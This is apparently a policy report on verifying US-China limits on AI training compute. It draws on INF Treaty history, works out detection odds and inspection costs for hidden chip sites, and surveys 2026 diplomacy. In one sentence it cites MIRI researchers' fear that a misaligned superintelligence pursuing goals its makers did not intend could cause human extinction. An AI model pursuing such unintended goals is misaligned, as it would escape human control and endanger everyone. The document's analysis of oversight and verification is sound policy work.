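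Nitze explained the reasoning in a December 1987 speech, reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only a right to inspect any place at any time would offer hope of preventing that, and Washington did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States. But the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without American intelligence noticing. The United States would also keep about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe, so a few hidden missiles would hardly change the balance.

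The verifiers also had plenty of time. Milburn and Watman pointed out that a major weapons program took at least ten years and that American intelligence could observe four of its five stages. Even with a 50 percent chance of noticing each stage, the United States would miss all four 6 percent of the time.

The Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988 despite a dispute over how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The Soviets declared 650 SS-20s, the missile that worried NATO most. According to a newspaper report in the CIA file, Pentagon leaders had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower the agency's estimate of the SS-20 force. In 1992, Secretary of State James A. Baker III added a requirement that START I verification reveal patterns of small violations that posed no immediate danger.

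American officials did miss some missiles. In 1990, East Germany announced it was eliminating its SS-23s, a type covered by the INF Treaty. American officials then learned that the Soviet Union had supplied 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. That is equal to about 4 percent of the 1,846 missiles the Soviets destroyed under the treaty. A state could similarly leave AI chips with a friendly company in a country that had not signed the agreement.

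Experts also disagreed about which violations mattered. Critics argued in the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* that Soviet violations were often militarily significant and that nothing had deterred them. Hafemeister considers the INF violations mostly sloppiness, and writes that even the radar at Krasnoyarsk, a clear breach of another treaty, was not militarily significant.

*The politics of verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats whether verification is adequate as a political judgment. It also gives examples of governments using verification as a pretext. President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspections if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, a condition Moscow was very unlikely to accept.

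Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects a vicious circle in AI. A state that fears spying limits what inspectors can see, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. In the rival state, opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which makes the fear of spying worse. Better AI could speed up the cycle, because a rival might later extract secrets from monitoring data that seemed harmless when it was collected.

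### How large is a decisive breach in AI?

Nitze's reasoning is less reassuring for AI, because developers need no flight tests and can practice on permitted models. A secret project still has stages that outsiders might notice: obtaining the chips, building the site and running the training. If outsiders had a 50 percent chance of noticing each stage, they would catch the project 88 percent of the time. But if a state had hidden the chips in a finished building before the agreement began, outsiders could notice only the training, and their chance of catching the project would fall to 50 percent.

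How much cheating matters depends on the agreement's purpose. Suppose the United States and China mainly want to stop each other from gaining a lasting lead. A hidden site with 30,000 H100s would need 2.6 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP of training. If the other side had kept its chips, it could match that in about 20 days with a single site the size of Colossus 2. A decisive breach would therefore take many more chips, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Outsiders noticed chip smuggling on that scale, but could not locate most of the chips.

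Scher and colleagues at MIRI fear that a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could cause human extinction. If they are right, a single secret model could be enough to do so, and training a second one would not help.

Daley considers a weaker bargain, in which states could train what they liked but would have to declare large runs in advance. It might appeal to two rivals who both expected AI development to continue and doubted that a small lead would last. If the leading state thought its lead could become permanent, it would have little reason to agree.

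The table applies the adequacy standard to a hidden site with 30,000 H100s. It assumes outsiders have a 50 percent chance of finding the site each year and need 90 days to confirm the discovery and respond. Both numbers are illustrative.

| Smallest run that would be decisive | Time the site needs | Chance of discovery before the run ends | Chance of discovery with 90 days left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
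| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 days | 2% | 0% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 96 days | 17% | 1% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 16 months | 60% | 53% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.6 years | 84% | 81% |

Existing tools might be adequate if only runs of 10²⁷ FLOP are dangerous, but they are inadequate if runs of 10²⁶ FLOP are dangerous too. A faster response would not fix this, since cutting the response time from 90 days to 10 would raise the chance of a timely discovery from 1 percent to only 15 percent. Daley writes that a regime that detects a run after the developer has trained and copied the model still provides information, but too late to serve as a warning.

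Late discovery could still deter some governments. A state that expected to be exposed eventually might fear sanctions, or fear that its rival would abandon the agreement and outspend it. These fears would be weaker if the state believed its new model would give it a permanent advantage.

The monitoring would also have to last as long as the agreement. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) notes that INF inspections ended in 2001, which left the treaty vulnerable to violation, and that the United States withdrew in 2019. Missile inspectors could at least confirm that the old missiles were gone, whereas states allowed to keep their chips under an AI agreement could begin a new violation in any year.

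### Inspectors now or better technology later

MIRI would make up for missing technology with physical access. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, inspections could start almost immediately, and the draft treaty would require any chips that inspectors could not verify to be switched off. Starting this early might require governments to give up a large amount of permitted computing.

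Harack and colleagues at Oxford pay more attention to what governments would refuse to show. They conclude that existing hardware can verify some agreements, and that rules on what data centers compute could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

In the meantime, *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) suggests starting with confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips. It lets an outsider confirm that a particular program ran on a company's private data without seeing the data. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version in which the participants inspect the program before running it on private data from more than one organization.

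Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from American or Chinese intelligence. For state secrets, Harack proposes a highly secure data center controlled by a neutral party and overseen by both sides. No one has built such a data center yet.

MIRI and the Oxford researchers would probably agree on how to begin at a commercial data center, where inspectors could count racks without touching the software. They differ more over military sites, where MIRI would accept switching off chips that nobody could verify, while the Oxford researchers want a system that armed forces could use without exposing their secrets. Neither approach would help much with hidden sites, so the table's percentages would stay about the same.

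### Could a partial regime be worse than none?

Some critics think the whole project is misconceived. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that what people call AI is a global system of computing devices, networks, data and software. If so, governments cannot regulate AI without also regulating much of general-purpose computing.

This objection is a good one against broad rules on AI, but it is weaker against limits on large clusters of specialized chips, because these have few owners. It becomes stronger as thresholds fall and the limits cover more ordinary computers.

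AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly warns that the nuclear analogy encourages unrealistic hopes of controlling the spread of models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) expects developers to get around any single point of control, including chips, and recommends combining several layers, possibly including compute thresholds.

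Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go furthest. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, they argue that an agreement would mainly restrain the side that kept it, because American law would force American companies to comply while the Chinese Communist Party could let Chinese companies cheat. They also argue that a slowdown would help China catch up in advanced chips and models, where it is behind.

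Detecting a violation might not lead to a penalty, either. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War but lacked the will to stop it. They also argue that AI is nearly impossible to verify, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no visible change in the hardware. They think computing time, model weights and talent don't lend themselves to inspections or limits. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They would rather deny China the chips and tools it needs, which they think could preserve a Western advantage for five to ten years.

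Dodge and Hochberg's claim about inspections is too sweeping. Inspectors can count chips and confirm that they are off, even though they can't see what a model is writing. Their preferred alternative also depends on tracking chips, including those already sold, and would have to work without China's cooperation. Smugglers moved an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China under a similar policy.

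The argument about unequal compliance is harder to answer. Because the United States is the more open country, equal inspection rights would still leave China more confident of American compliance than the United States would be of Chinese compliance. The United States could ask for extra access to make up for this, such as resident inspectors at Chinese chip plants, but China would probably want something in return.

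An incomplete verification regime gives false assurance only if a government overestimates what its findings prove. If Washington remembered that an inspection that finds no violations proves little about hidden sites, and kept using its satellites and spies, it would know more than it would without inspections. But leaders might hear that inspectors had found no violations, as they once did in Iraq, and then cut intelligence budgets or stop preparing for a breach.

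### How soon could it start, and what would it cost?

Several tools could start operating before an agreement or soon after one. The times and costs in the table are rough estimates, and the time needed to visit every site is a guess.

| Tool | When it could start | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Now, without an agreement | $5 million a year for weekly images of 100 sites |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Now, where governments can demand them | Low, since companies already keep them |
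| Power meters on buildings | Weeks to months after an agreement | Low, since utilities already meter large sites |
| Declarations and a chip registry | Four months to a year after an agreement | Mostly staff time |
| Site visits, counts and seals | Weeks for the first sites, perhaps a year or two for all of them | About $50,000 a visit |
| Network taps and re-running of work | Weeks or months to install, once engineers finish the design | A target of under 10 percent of the hardware's price |
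| Tamper-proof counters inside chips | Five and a half to eight years | Unknown |

Inspections would be cheap compared with the chips. If the world's 53 million H100-equivalents were in 530 sites of 100,000 each, monthly inspections would require about 6,400 visits a year and cost around $320 million, roughly the price of 10,000 H100s. This would take about 500 inspectors, working in teams of four that each visited one site a week. Larger sites have more racks to count, so the cost could be higher.

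At 10 percent of the hardware's price, network taps for the same data center with 10,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, or 50 times the yearly cost of monthly visits. That might still be worth paying if it let permitted work continue at a site that would otherwise have to shut down.

The last row of the table shows a problem with any plan to wait for better chips. Ansari finds that the hardware mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature. By the time they are in wide use, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and the list of factories to supervise may no longer be short.

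Negotiating could take longer than installing the simpler tools. The INF Treaty took six years to negotiate, and it covered missiles that both sides already knew how to count.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither the United States nor China had publicly accepted any verification of AI limits by early December 2026, although the two had begun to talk. After a May summit in Beijing, China announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal outcome. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had made no similar announcement.

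Washington confirmed the dialogue in September, when Xi Jinping visited the United States. Its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, though the White House did not define an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

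A hotline could be useful in a crisis, but each side would hear only what the other chose to report. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An international inspectorate would presumably count as global governance, though inspections between the two countries might not.

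Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says both sides want a human involved before any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

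That rule would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips. A rival would have to inspect software and command procedures inside secret military systems, and the state that owns them could change the software the day after the inspection.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200s it could still buy because it was building up its own chip industry. If China continues to do so, access to Chinese factories will matter even more to an agreement.

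Some people in the industry want the talks to cover verification. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to prepare for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research. IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes a more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel".

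Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by twelve authors published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, 2026, examines how to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that another country could check. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three as complementary. Judging by the names, oversight would include inspectors and audits, proof would include cryptographic evidence, and infrastructure would include monitored chips and data centers.

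The twelve authors do not claim to have a system ready for use. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing, and discussion with governments and companies. The paper is probably most valuable for giving Chinese and American researchers a common vocabulary for the problem.

At least one other Chinese scholar favors technical proof. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, recommends tamper-evident records of what models do and cryptographic evidence that does not reveal their weights or data. These methods would be less intrusive than inspections, but they would verify only the behavior of declared models and could not reveal undeclared chips.

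China has some experience with foreign inspectors. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes how the IAEA inspects civilian nuclear facilities there alongside Chinese agencies, and suggests the arrangement as a precedent for AI. Opening military data centers to inspectors would be a much bigger step. The Soviet Union took a comparable step in 1987 by signing the INF Treaty, the first US treaty to allow American inspectors on Soviet soil, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007).

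The two countries would also have to decide what to negotiate first. In the early nuclear talks, the United States wanted to settle how to verify disarmament before committing to it, while the Soviet Union wanted the commitment first. As SIPRI recounts, the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin compared the American approach to arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods.

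Joint experiments might avoid this dispute because they would not commit either side to a limit. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments used its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An AI version would have to move much faster. It could begin at two commercial data centers, one in each country, where engineers would hide some of the chips and inspectors from the other side would try to discover how many were missing.
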